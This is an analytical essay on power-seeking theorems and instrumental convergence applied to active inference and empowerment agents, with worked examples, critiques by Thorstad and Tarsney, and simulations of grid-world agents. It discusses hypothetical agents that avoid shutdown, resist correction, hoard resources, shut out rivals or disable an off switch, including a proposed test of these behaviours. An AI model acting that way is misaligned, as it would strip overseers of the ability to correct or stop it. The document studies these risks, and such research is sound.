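Active inference agents differ in their preferences, planning schemes and curiosity, and each of these can push an agent towards options or away from them. A general claim about such agents has to average over these differences. For preferences, the theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues offer a way to do this by holding the world fixed and counting how many of the goals an agent might have would lead it to keep its options open. The theorems make precise what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying alive or gathering resources.

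### POWER and what "most" goals favour

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their agent always knows which state it is in, and its policy is a rule from states to actions. A goal is a reward function $R$, which gives each state a number. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\delta)$ is the most reward an agent starting in state $s$ could expect to collect, when each further step into the future shrinks rewards by the discount rate $\delta$. POWER averages this value over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

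$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\delta) = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\delta) - R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\delta$ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave, like that of the robot with clamped wheels, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can choose between two states and settle in the better one, POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two numbers. For a robot that could settle at any of four docks, it is 4/5. An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have more POWER on average.

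Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment. Empowerment has to be calculated over a chosen time horizon, and they construct a world where its value alternates between odd and even horizons without converging. They also compare two worlds that have equal empowerment at every horizon, although only one lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a later state independently. POWER is higher in that world for most distributions of goals. They acknowledge that empowerment might handle such cases if it measured control over whole trajectories.

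POWER has its own weakness because it depends on $\mathcal{D}$. If every goal in the distribution rewards being clamped, the clamped state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues deal with this by counting permutations. Permuting a goal means reassigning its rewards among the states, and the set of all a goal's permutations is its *orbit*. They define a statement as holding for "most" goals if, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many goals as it is false for, not counting ties.

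The basic result compares two actions, left and right. Suppose that some swap of states turns every future available after going left into a future available after going right. If left is strictly better for some goal, swapping the rewards in the same way gives a goal for which right is strictly better, and different original goals always give different swapped goals. Right is therefore strictly better for at least as many goals in each orbit as left is. If right also leads to a further future that is uniquely best for some goal, then in some orbits right is strictly better for more goals than left is. The proof also assumes that the agent can reach the states in question only by making this choice now.

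The symmetry is hard to satisfy exactly, but a second theorem requires less. It applies to agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time, so only the states they end up cycling through matter. For most goals, such an agent heads towards the larger of two similar sets of cycles. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so an agent that can reach several other places to settle will avoid shutdown for most goals. The theorem does not imply that the agent will avoid passing through any particular resting place. A robot may well cross the middle of a room even if it would rarely choose to stay there.

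Optimal agents also don't always go where POWER is highest. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. With independent random rewards, the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because for most goals it is a detour. POWER is a mean, so a few goals that gain a lot can raise it, whereas the count over an orbit weights every goal equally.

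### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Active inference agents often choose by softmax and do not always take the best option, so a theorem about optimal agents would leave many of them out. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker property. Let $f(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that a decision-maker with goal parameters $\theta$ brings about an outcome in the set $A$. The decision-maker is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if there is a permutation $\phi$ such that, for every $\theta$,

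$$f(A\mid\theta) > f(B\mid\theta) \;\Longrightarrow\; f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta) < f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

In words, whenever the agent leans towards $A$, rearranging its goal in a fixed way makes it lean towards $B$.

They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A fruit has the highest utility in four of the six, so an agent that maximizes utility stays alive in those four.

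Much less capable agents show the same tendency. One that always picks the *worst* outcome also ends with a fruit in four of the six cases. A softmax agent at a temperature of 1 chooses fruit with a probability of at least 0.993 in the same four cases as the maximizer. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is more likely to choose fruit in two cases and equally likely to choose fruit or the ghost in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. It also grows with the number of options. If $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$, then at least $n$ times as many permutations favour $B$ as favour $A$.

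An agent is not retargetable if it always goes left, or if it cannot find its way to other outcomes. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, whatever it is rewarded for. Turner and Tadepalli expect algorithms to become more retargetable as they get better at exploring and planning. The rat that planned three moves ahead had the same limitation as DQN. It never got past the barrier of shocks because its preferences could not lead it to a place beyond its planning horizon.

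### Carrying the count over to active inference

Turner and Tadepalli state their results for utilities and rewards. The derivation below uses the formulas for expected free energy and is not a published theorem.

Start with the easiest case, in which each policy (again a sequence of actions) leads to one certain outcome that the agent can observe without error. Ambiguity is zero, and risk is the negative log probability of the outcome under the preference prior:

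$$G(\pi) = -\ln\tilde{P}(o_\pi).$$

The log preference $\ln\tilde{P}(o)$ serves as a utility. Rearranging the probabilities in the preference prior rearranges these utilities. The rearranged prior is still a probability distribution, so the agent could have had it, and the requirement that preferences sum to one causes no difficulty here.

Suppose one action leads to outcome $a$, and another leads to a place where the agent can choose $b$ or $c$. The agent's preferences for the three outcomes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, in some order. It goes to $a$ only if its preference for $a$ is 0.7, which happens in two of the six orders. In the other four, it takes the action that lets it choose between $b$ and $c$. This is the same count as in the Pac-Man example, and any three different preferences would give it.

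An agent that samples from the three outcomes by softmax favours the larger set more strongly. At a precision of 1, it chooses each outcome with the probability its prior assigns. If those probabilities are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, it ends in $b$ or $c$ with probability at least 0.6 under all six ways of assigning them to the outcomes.

The derivation extends to longer plans. If the preference prior is the same at every step and nothing is left to chance, then

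$$G(\pi) = -\sum_o n_o(\pi)\,\ln\tilde{P}(o),$$

where $n_o(\pi)$ is the number of steps the agent will spend observing $o$. This has the form that Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires, a list of visits multiplied by a list of utilities.

When outcomes are uncertain, risk is no longer an expected utility, because it also rewards the entropy of the predictions. The count can survive this. Turner and Tadepalli prove a more general version that needs only one thing of a scoring rule, apart from some technical conditions: relabelling the outcomes in the options and in the goal together must leave the scores unchanged. KL divergence has this property,

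$$D_{KL}[\phi\cdot Q\,\|\,\phi\cdot\tilde{P}] = D_{KL}[Q\,\|\,\tilde{P}],$$

because it compares two distributions outcome by outcome and the names of the outcomes don't matter. Imagine three machines, each of which tosses a coin between a different pair of three outcomes. One machine stands alone, and the other two stand together behind a door. An agent that minimizes risk picks the machine that leaves out the outcome it likes least. For four of the six arrangements of any three different preferences, this takes it through the door.

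### When ambiguity overturns the count

Ambiguity lacks this property. It belongs to the agent's sensors, so it stays where it is when the preferences move. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are rooms, and the agent has preferences about which room it is in. Room $a$ has a steady lamp. In $b$ and $c$ the lamp shows one of two colours at random, so each carries an ambiguity of $\ln 2$. Then

$$G(a) = -\ln\tilde{P}(a), \qquad G(b) = -\ln\tilde{P}(b)+\ln 2 = -\ln\frac{\tilde{P}(b)}{2},$$

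and likewise for $c$. The agent gives up the steady lamp only if it prefers one of the other rooms more than twice as much as $a$. The table shows where an agent that takes the lowest score goes under two sets of preferences. Each row stands for two of the six permutations, since $b$ and $c$ can trade places.

| Preference for $a$ | Preferences for $b$ and $c$ | All lamps steady | Random lamps in $b$ and $c$ |
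|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 and 0.1 | $a$ | $a$ |
| 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.1 | $b$ or $c$ | $b$ or $c$ |
| 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.2 | $b$ or $c$ | $b$ or $c$ |
| 0.4 | 0.35 and 0.25 | $a$ | $a$ |
| 0.35 | 0.4 and 0.25 | $b$ or $c$ | $a$ |
| 0.25 | 0.4 and 0.35 | $b$ or $c$ | $a$ |

With preferences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the count stays at four in six. With the milder preferences of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, it falls to zero, because the agent chooses the place with no further options under every permutation. The agent is therefore not retargetable from $a$ to the other two rooms by Turner and Tadepalli's definition.

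Ambiguity can also have the opposite effect. If only room $a$ had a random lamp, the agent with the milder preferences would choose $b$ or $c$ in all six cases. Whether ambiguity strengthens or weakens the tendency therefore depends on whether the places with more options also have clearer observations. If a designer models shutdown as a state with one certain observation, its ambiguity is zero, so an agent in a noisy world has less reason to avoid it.

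Sharper preferences restore the number of permutations in which the agent chooses $b$ or $c$. If we raise each of the milder preferences to the power $\beta$ and rescale them to sum to one, that number is two out of six at $\beta=2$ and four at $\beta=6$. A lamp with two colours has an ambiguity of at most 0.69 nats, while the preference of 3,000 to 1 on the frozen lake amounts to 8 nats. For agents with goals that sharp, ambiguity of this size would rarely change the result.

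Curiosity about how the world works has a similar effect. A bonus for learning the parameters of its model favors visiting places the agent knows little about, whatever its preferences. The bonus therefore tilts every member of an orbit in the same direction until the agent has nothing left to learn.

### When active inference maximizes reward

The theorems also apply directly if an active inference agent acts exactly as a reward maximizer would, because Turner and colleagues proved them for optimal agents. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa and colleagues worked out when this happens. Their proofs use what they call the zero-temperature limit, in which $\beta$, the sharpness of the agent's preferences, grows without limit and all the probability lies on the most rewarding states. They also assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world.

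In that limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also maximizes expected reward. This holds even when the agent sees only part of its world, provided that it infers the hidden states exactly. Ambiguity then only helps to break ties, as one would expect from raising $\beta$ in the lamp example.

However, an optimal agent adapts to what happens, so finding the best fixed sequence of actions is not the same as acting optimally. Da Costa and colleagues compare active inference with backward induction, which finds the best action at the last step, then at the step before that, and so on back to the present. They prove that the standard scheme, which adds up the weights of all sequences beginning with the same action, is optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but that this guarantee does not extend to longer plans. The recursive scheme of sophisticated inference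 is optimal over any finite horizon because in the limit it is backward induction.

The flaw in the standard scheme that earlier drew the robot to the clamping dock can also reverse the count over goals. Suppose the robot moves twice and cares only about where it ends up. If it first enters the clamping dock, it ends at $a$ whatever it does next. If it first enters the open dock, its second move takes it to $b$ or $c$. At a precision of 1, the weight of the clamping dock is $2\tilde{P}(a)$, because two sequences end at $a$, and the weight of the open dock is $\tilde{P}(b)+\tilde{P}(c)$. The robot therefore picks the clamping dock whenever its preference for $a$ is above 1/3. With preferences of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, this happens in four of the six permutations. With the same preferences, a recursive planner that expects to take its best second move picks the open dock in four of the six.

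Sharpening the preferences fixes this example, since at $\beta=6$ the standard scheme also picks the open dock in four cases. It does not help when chance determines which action is right. Suppose a door puts the robot on a random side of a room, and to reach a charger it must turn left from one side and right from the other. Every fixed sequence of actions fails half the time, though a robot that looked before turning would never fail. The standard scheme scores the room as if the robot had only a 50% chance of reaching the charger, so it may choose a worse but certain option instead.

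The power-seeking theorems therefore apply almost fully to a recursive agent with very sharp preferences, exact inference and a known world. One mismatch is that the theorem about avoiding shutdown assumes unlimited time, while these agents plan over a finite horizon. Turner and Tadepalli's version mostly resolves this mismatch, because it can count the outcomes an agent can reach after a set number of steps. Inexact inference is a bigger problem in practice. Da Costa and colleagues note that, to save computation, the published version of sophisticated inference does not generally infer states exactly, so how nearly it maximizes reward depends on how good its approximations are.

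### Is instrumental convergence the same as minimizing expected free energy?

This counting would be unnecessary if instrumental convergence and minimizing expected free energy were the same. The argument for equating them is that active inference does not fix how far ahead an agent should plan, so arguably it should plan over its whole life, which for an AI system might have no end. Total expected free energy over an endless future is infinite, but on this argument the agent can still improve by learning to plan accurately further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will seek these capacities.

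With a finite set of possible outcomes, neither risk nor ambiguity can be negative, so each step added to a plan either raises their total or leaves it unchanged. An agent that tried to lower this total by changing its planning horizon would therefore shorten the horizon. Planning further ahead often leads to better results, but the total includes no direct reward for it.

An agent may also gain little from better plans. If a robot is permanently docked in front of a green lamp and has a preference of 0.999 for green, its risk is 0.001 nats at every step. Greater abilities could lower its expected free energy by at most that much per step. The robot therefore minimizes expected free energy about as well as any agent can, even though it has no control over its future.

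Expected free energy is also a different kind of idea from instrumental convergence. It is a score that one agent gives its policies under one preference prior, whereas instrumental convergence is the claim that many goals favour the same means. The theorems allow exceptions to that claim. In the Pac-Man example, two of the six goals favour the ghost. An agent whose goal is an exception, such as one that wants to be clamped, still minimizes expected free energy, so the two ideas cannot be the same.

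Part of the argument still holds. A long horizon gives an agent time to benefit from resources and open options, and over unlimited time most reward functions favour larger sets of states that the agent can settle in. But this again relies on counting how many goals favour an outcome, which the equation was meant to replace.

### What a count over goals says about one agent

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) concludes from the theorems that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most goals conflict with human ones. Turner and colleagues are more cautious, writing that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, that the real world is mostly only partly observable, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. The step from "most goals" to "very probably" assumes that an agent's actual goal is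 something like a random draw from the orbit.

The philosopher David Thorstad calls this assumption *designer neutrality* and criticizes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He argues that people want to know what agents will do given the goals that designers choose, and they can't learn this from a count that ignores the designers. At most, the count shows that designers should use some judgement. Thorstad accepts that choosing a safe goal may be hard, but says this needs a separate argument.

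Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this point. They acknowledge that the count gives every permutation equal weight, although some are more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that goals that create no bad incentives may still be hard to specify. That worry is reasonable, but the theorems do not measure how hard such goals are to specify.

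The objection is especially strong for active inference, because a designer usually writes the preference prior explicitly. If the designer gives 0.7 to $a$, the agent goes to $a$, and the four permutations that lead elsewhere describe agents that nobody built. Many of the permutations are also goals that nobody would write. For example, if we permute the prior of the robot that prefers a battery level between 40% and 80%, it might like levels of 3%, 41% and 96% and dislike everything near them. An orbit consists mostly of such goals, and each counts as much as a sensible one.

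Counting goals would be more informative for agents whose preferences nobody chose, but weighting the goals equally looks wrong even for them. An agent that learns its preferences from experience can come to favour states it cannot leave, as the agent in the hole on the frozen lake did, and such goals are a minority in the theorems' count.

Thorstad also argues that people conclude more from the theorems than they establish. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not how far an agent would go to do so. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's own goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught. To support a forecast of catastrophe, the theorems would have to show that agents pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. If power-seeking means choosing actions that keep or enlarge the set of possible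 futures, then the theorems do concern power-seeking, and Thorstad's objection limits only the conclusions that can be drawn from it.

Turner and Tadepalli warn in a footnote that reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce an agent that tries to maximize its reward. Reward changes a neural network during training, and the network may end up pursuing something else. We may therefore learn little about the trained agent from a theorem about optimizing a reward function. This worry applies less to a hand-built active inference agent, since it uses its preference prior every time it scores a policy. The worry applies again when neural networks learn the agent's model or replace its planning, because the agent's behaviour then depends on what those networks learned as well as on the written prior.

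### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to some of these objections. Tarsney agrees with Thorstad that the existing theorems rest on special assumptions about goals and environments, and tries to prove a more general result. In the model, an agent faces a decision tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utilities come from a random process that treats all outcomes alike, rules no utilities out and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. Each branch offers the agent a set of *lotteries*, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from there.

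Tarsney gives three definitions of what it means for one branch to confer more power than another, and proves how strongly each predicts the agent's choice:

| Branch X confers more power than branch Y if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and others besides | chooses X more often than Y |
| every lottery in Y lies strictly inside the set that X offers, so that X extends Y in every direction | chooses X with probability 1 |
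| X offers every lottery that Y does after a relabelling of the outcomes, and others besides | chooses X at least as often as Y, but not always more often |

These results support some familiar claims. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, so survival gives it at least as much power if it could have had that same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. An agent may also take a risk to gain power. If one branch extends another in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent to all outcomes will accept some small chance of a bad result to reach the larger branch.

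But the stronger definitions rarely apply. Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so neither branch's set of lotteries contains the other's. Relabelling allows more branches to be compared, but the prediction is weaker. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more options, but outcome 3 has the same probability in every lottery, so the half of random agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up.

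Tarsney also proves that no convergent instrumental goal, including power, can rank every pair of options. When such a goal doesn't rank two options, instrumental convergence doesn't help predict which an agent will choose unless we know something about its final goals. Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may predict little, except for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This exception fits the definitions, because an agent that could bring about almost any lottery has a set that surrounds nearly every alternative.

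Tarsney's proofs assume an agent that maximizes expected utility, which an active inference agent need not do. Suppose a robot can either take over a switch that sets any of three outcomes, or let a machine pick one at random and then show it clearly. The switch gives the robot absolute power over the outcome. The robot could also copy the machine by using the switch at random, and the machine's single lottery lies in the middle of all the lotteries the switch allows. Tarsney's strongest result therefore applies, and almost every expected-utility maximizer takes the switch.

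Suppose the robot now has preferences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and minimizes expected free energy, scoring each setting of the switch as a separate policy. Its best setting has a risk of 0.357 nats and the machine has a risk of 0.324, so the robot leaves the outcome to chance. This is the satiation that comes from matching a distribution. Permuting the preferences doesn't change the result, so all six members of the orbit turn down absolute power. With preferences of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the risk is 0.105 for the best setting and 0.934 for the machine, so the robot takes the switch.

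## Simulations that compare the agents

Most of the cases in which active inference and empowerment disagree, including the robot that turns down a switch, are thought experiments. Few researchers have run both agents in the same simulated world. The most direct comparisons come from Rubén Moreno-Bote's group at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. The group also devised MOP, the principle of maximizing the entropy of future paths, and includes an MOP agent as a third agent in its comparisons.

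### Worlds the agents can see in full

The first comparison, *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023), used a grid world and a cart-pole, a cart that slides along a track while balancing a pole. The agents could observe the whole state of each world. The active inference and empowerment agents both kept to a small set of states and actions, while the MOP agent roamed the grid and made its pole sway.

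Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues published fuller results in 2024. Their grid had four rooms with a food source in each, and an agent died if it ran out of energy. Both agents had few habits, but their habits differed. The empowerment maximizer, which looked five steps ahead, went back and forth between the middle of a room, where it could reach the most places, and the food, which it visited when its energy ran low. The active inference agent planned 200 steps ahead. In a poster on the same comparison, Moreno-Bote, Ferro and Ramírez-Ruiz note that even a tiny preference for a food source makes this agent's behaviour deterministic.

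On the cart-pole, both agents kept the pole close to upright. Empowerment is highest near upright because the pole is unstable there, so a small push either way soon leads to a very different position. The active inference agent was avoiding death, which here means letting the pole tip so far that the run ends. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world, an active inference agent with flat preferences apart from an aversion to death acts exactly like an agent that earns a reward for every step it survives. The proof assumes that the agent plans over an unlimited future and discounts it.

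Kiefer, who works at the active inference software company VERSES, objects that these experiments leave out the problem active inference is meant to solve. If an agent sees the whole state, ambiguity, one of the two terms in expected free energy, is zero under every policy and can't affect which policy the agent chooses. Kiefer adds that the MOP agents in the published experiments by default counted the entropy of their actions but not of the resulting states.

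### Two food sources with hidden contents

Manolis Mylonas and Moreno-Bote addressed the first objection in September 2026. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, they put the agents in a partly hidden world, a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners, eight moves apart. At every step the agent moves one cell or stays put, and uses one unit of energy. It can store up to 30 units and gains 15 when it lands on a source that has food. It dies when its energy reaches zero.

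Each source is either full or empty and has a 20% chance of switching at every step. The agent can tell whether a source is full only by standing on it. Anywhere else, its reading of that source is random, with full and empty equally likely. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote describe a second version in which the agent's visits affect how quickly a source empties. But the parameters they list give a visited source the same 20% chance of emptying as an unvisited one, so either the list contains a misprint or the two versions are identical.

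All three agents track the probability that each of the two sources is full, update it by Bayes' rule and plan with it in steps of 0.1. Position, energy and these two probabilities combine into about 94,000 possible situations. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

The active inference agent scores each action by its expected free energy, discounting future steps by a factor of 0.99 per step. Its preference prior over position and energy is flat, except that it gives a very low probability to having no energy. The program starts with guessed scores for every situation and recalculates them from one another until they stop changing, which takes 300 to 400 rounds. It then applies the usual softmax to the scores.

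The program computes the MOP agent in the same way and with the same discount, but counts only the entropy of the agent's choices. It still gives no weight to the entropy of the next state, so Kiefer's second objection applies here too.

Empowerment can't be built up from one step to the next, so the program calculates it differently. In each situation, it lists all 3,125 sequences of five actions and predicts the position, energy and readings of the two sources that the agent would observe at the end of each sequence. It uses these predictions to calculate the situation's empowerment. The agent acts deterministically to maximize this value. This agent's horizon is five steps, while a discount of 0.99 gives the other two agents an effective horizon of about 100.

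### Where the agents went

At high precision, the active inference agent went to one food source and stayed there. The empowerment maximizer also settled at a source and explored only a little nearby. The MOP agent visited both sources in 94% of its episodes. It switched from varied movement to looking for food when it had about 15 units of energy.

Raising the active inference agent's precision from 0.5 to 10 made it live longer and concentrate its time in fewer cells. Its average life rose from 539 steps to 4,883. The entropy of the cells it occupied fell from 2.7 nats to 0.7, equivalent to going from dividing its time evenly among 15 cells to dividing it evenly between two. At a precision of 1 or less, it visited both sources in 80% to 85% of episodes. At 2.5, it reached the second source in only 5% of episodes, and at 10, it spent 99.8% of its time on a single source.

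MOP has no precision to adjust. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote therefore compared it with active inference at a precision of 0.8, where the two agents lived about equally long and chose their actions with similar randomness:

| Measure | MOP | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between the sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from the nearest source | 42% | 22% |

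The active inference agent made fewer trips than the MOP agent at every precision tested. The paper concludes that MOP achieves both exploration and survival, while active inference has to trade one for the other.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote call empowerment "qualitatively similar" to active inference, but there is less evidence for this. They give maps of where the empowerment maximizer spent its time, sample paths and average lifespans, but they report trip counts and results at different precisions only for the other two agents.

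### Why they stayed by the food

An agent that maximized only its survival time would also stay at one source in this world. Suppose it is at an empty source with nine units of energy left. Waiting gives it an 83% chance that the source will refill within eight steps, while walking to the other source takes eight steps and gives it about an even chance of finding food. The food-maximizing agent in the 2024 study by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also stayed at one source most of the time. Staying by the food is therefore weak evidence that an agent values options.

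Expected free energy adds two reasons to stay on a source that are unrelated to survival. An agent on a source reads the source's contents without error, so its ambiguity is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, lower than elsewhere. The source may also switch before the next step, so the agent can't be sure whether it will gain energy. This uncertainty has an entropy of 0.50 nats, which lowers risk by the same amount under flat preferences. Each step on a source therefore scores 1.19 nats better than a step elsewhere, without counting the aversion to death.

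The size of this advantage depends on how Mylonas and Moreno-Bote reformulated the score, because their preference prior leaves out the agent's readings of the food sources. If flat preferences covered those readings too, expected free energy would reduce to negative information gain (plus a constant), and the advantage would be only the 0.50 nats that the agent learns at each step on the source. They also replaced the tree search of sophisticated inference with value iteration and added the discount. They favour MOP, which Moreno-Bote helped to devise, so it would be useful for people who build active inference agents to repeat the comparison.

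Because the food is hidden, the ambiguity term can affect the agent's choices, as Kiefer wanted. But the only clear readings are at the food sources, so the simulation can't show whether the food or the clear reading keeps the agent there. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active inference agents to explore more broadly in richer worlds, where uncertainty is spread over many places. The ambiguity term alone would not produce this exploration, because it favours a clear reading no matter how many times the agent has already taken it. The agent would also need a reward for learning something new.

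The aversion to death was partly a matter of choice too. The preference prior gives having no energy a probability of one in a million, which costs 13.8 nats per step. Added up over an endless, discounted future, this comes to 1,382. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the cost of death to 100 instead, which corresponds to a preference of 0.37, and they report what happens at other values:

- At a cost of 0, an agent with a precision below about 2.5 prefers a nearly dead state to a well-fed one. A likely reason is that wandering adds ambiguity to its score at every step, and death puts an end to this.
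- At a cost of 100, the agent both survives and explores, which is why they chose this value.
- At a cost of 1,382, it lives much longer but keeps to a small part of the grid.

The cost makes almost no difference at very high precision. At lower precision, the same objective in the same world can produce an agent that starves itself or one that takes hardly any risks, depending on one number the designers set.

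The empowerment maximizer stayed near one food source for different reasons. Food matters to it once it could starve within its planning horizon. Its observations also include its energy, so being near food may raise its empowerment by letting it choose between different final energy levels. From one source, the other is three moves beyond its planning horizon. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote suggest that a ten-step horizon would include the other source, but this would require evaluating nearly ten million action sequences in each situation. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) notes that short-term and long-term empowerment generally lead to different actions. The resemblance to active inference might therefore disappear with a longer horizon.

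Staying at a source keeps an agent from running out of possible futures, so it could count as mild power-seeking, but it could equally be called caution. The grid gives an agent almost no way to do more than this, because the agent's energy store has a fixed limit and there is nothing to build or unlock and no other agents to exclude.

### Worlds with more to gain

Empowerment maximizers do gather resources in richer environments. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained them in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The method uses two policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. The first learns a set of skills, and a state's estimated empowerment is higher when this policy can carry out more skills with distinguishable results from there. The second learns to reach states where this estimate is high.

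The agents collected wood and saplings, made a crafting table and used it to make tools. They avoided or killed zombies, and early in training they built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. They unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without rewards. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

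This last result bears on active inference, although Ji and colleagues did not test an active inference agent. In a deterministic, fully observable world, an active inference agent whose only strong preference is to avoid death acts like a survival maximizer. If the same held in Crafter, the agent would learn to stay alive but would not collect tools. It may not hold, because Crafter involves chance and agents see only part of it, and because information gain could give them another reason to try things out. Still, the result suggests that an aversion to death alone would not make an active inference agent gather resources as widely as an empowerment maximizer does.

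The gathering in Crafter is also partly due to how Ji and colleagues measured empowerment. They counted only influence over the agent's inventory, which gives the agent an obvious reason to collect things. They did this because the agent could otherwise gain empowerment from skills such as lowering its own health. The choice of variables also mattered in their simulation of an ant that shared an arena with a ball. The ant went to the middle of the arena when empowerment covered its body and the ball, and went to the ball when empowerment covered only the ball's position. The designer's choice of variables therefore shapes what an empowerment maximizer pursues, much as the preference prior does for an active inference agent.

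*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) adds an empowerment term to active inference and matches instrumental goals to the terms of the combined objective. It matches resource acquisition and freedom from interference to empowerment, and self-preservation to both empowerment and curiosity. A simulation could test this by removing the empowerment term. If the matching is right, the agent should acquire less, and any remaining acquisition would have to come from its preferences or curiosity.

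*Modeling Sustainable Resource Management using Active Inference* (Albarracin, Hipolito et al., 2024) comes closest to testing whether active inference agents take too much. Its agent strongly prefers to be full and has no preference about how much food is left. Eating uses up the food, which grows back when the agent abstains. The agent plans three steps ahead and learns to skip meals even when it isn't completely full.

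This restraint is instrumental, since the agent leaves food now in order to eat later. Albarracin and colleagues also restricted the agent's policies to encourage consistent and sustainable behaviour, which may account for some of the restraint. The agent also has no competition for the food. If a rival ate whatever it left, the agent would have much less reason to hold back, and might do better to eat first or keep the rival away.

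Researchers have built active inference models with several agents, but for other purposes. *Interactive inference* (2022) models people cooperating on a joint action, and *EcoNet* (2025) plans household energy use. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues studied how an agent interacts with another creature, but they used MOP agents for this, not active inference or empowerment agents. In one of their worlds, a mouse lures a cat around an obstacle and then takes the food the cat had been near. In another, the agent can open or close a fence that confines its pet. It leaves the fence open almost all the time when the entropy of the next state (including the pet's position) counts as much as the entropy of its own actions. The fence is open about half the time when the entropy of the next state doesn't count at all.

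No published experiment appears to run an active inference agent and an empowerment maximizer together in an environment where they could hoard resources, exclude a rival or disable an off switch.

### A test that would tell the objectives apart

Such an experiment could start from the food grid. Both agents should have the same model of the world, sensors and planning horizon. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) shows one way to extend an empowerment maximizer's horizon, which is to treat the empowerment of each state as a reward collected over time and compute the total by value iteration. The agent can then plan far ahead, but each reward still counts only the outcomes within a few steps. The experimenters should therefore also run the active inference agent with a five-step horizon.

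The simulations should also separate the clear reading from the food. For example, a window in the middle of the grid could be the only place from which the agent can see what either source contains. An agent that had stayed at the food because of the clear reading would now spend more time at the window.

They could then add one opportunity at a time. The table gives the behaviour that the formulas predict for an active inference agent. In every row but the last, the agent's preferences concern only whether it is fed.

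| Addition to the grid | Empowerment maximizer | Active inference agent |
|---|---|---|
| A room that always feeds the agent but locks behind it | Stays out | Enters if food outside is unreliable enough |
| Spare batteries, when food is always at hand | Collects those it could use within its horizon | Has no reason to collect them |
| A gate that controls where a harmless rival can go | Values access to the gate if it can see the effect on the rival | Has no reason to use the gate |
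| The same gate, when the rival eats the agent's food | Values access to the gate, and more so if hunger would limit its own movement | Shuts the rival out if it expects to go hungry otherwise |
| An off switch that the agent can disable | Disables it if shutdown could come within its horizon | Depends on its preference for being switched off |

These predictions leave out curiosity, so the experimenters should let the agents learn how everything works before the test begins.

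The two agents differ most clearly in the locked room. Suppose the active inference agent's preferences are 99% for being fed and 1% for being hungry, and that outside the room it would be hungry 5% of the time, depending on a hidden state that it can observe clearly. Its risk is then 0.010 nats per step inside the room and 0.041 outside, so it goes in. The empowerment maximizer stays out because it has five distinguishable moves outside (2.32 bits of empowerment) and none inside.

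The same room can also distinguish active inference from ordinary planning. If the agent would be hungry only 2% of the time outside, the risk there falls to 0.004 nats, and the active inference agent also stays outside. An expected-utility planner with the same preferences would still go in, because it gains from every reduction in hunger. The experiment should include such a planner as a third agent.

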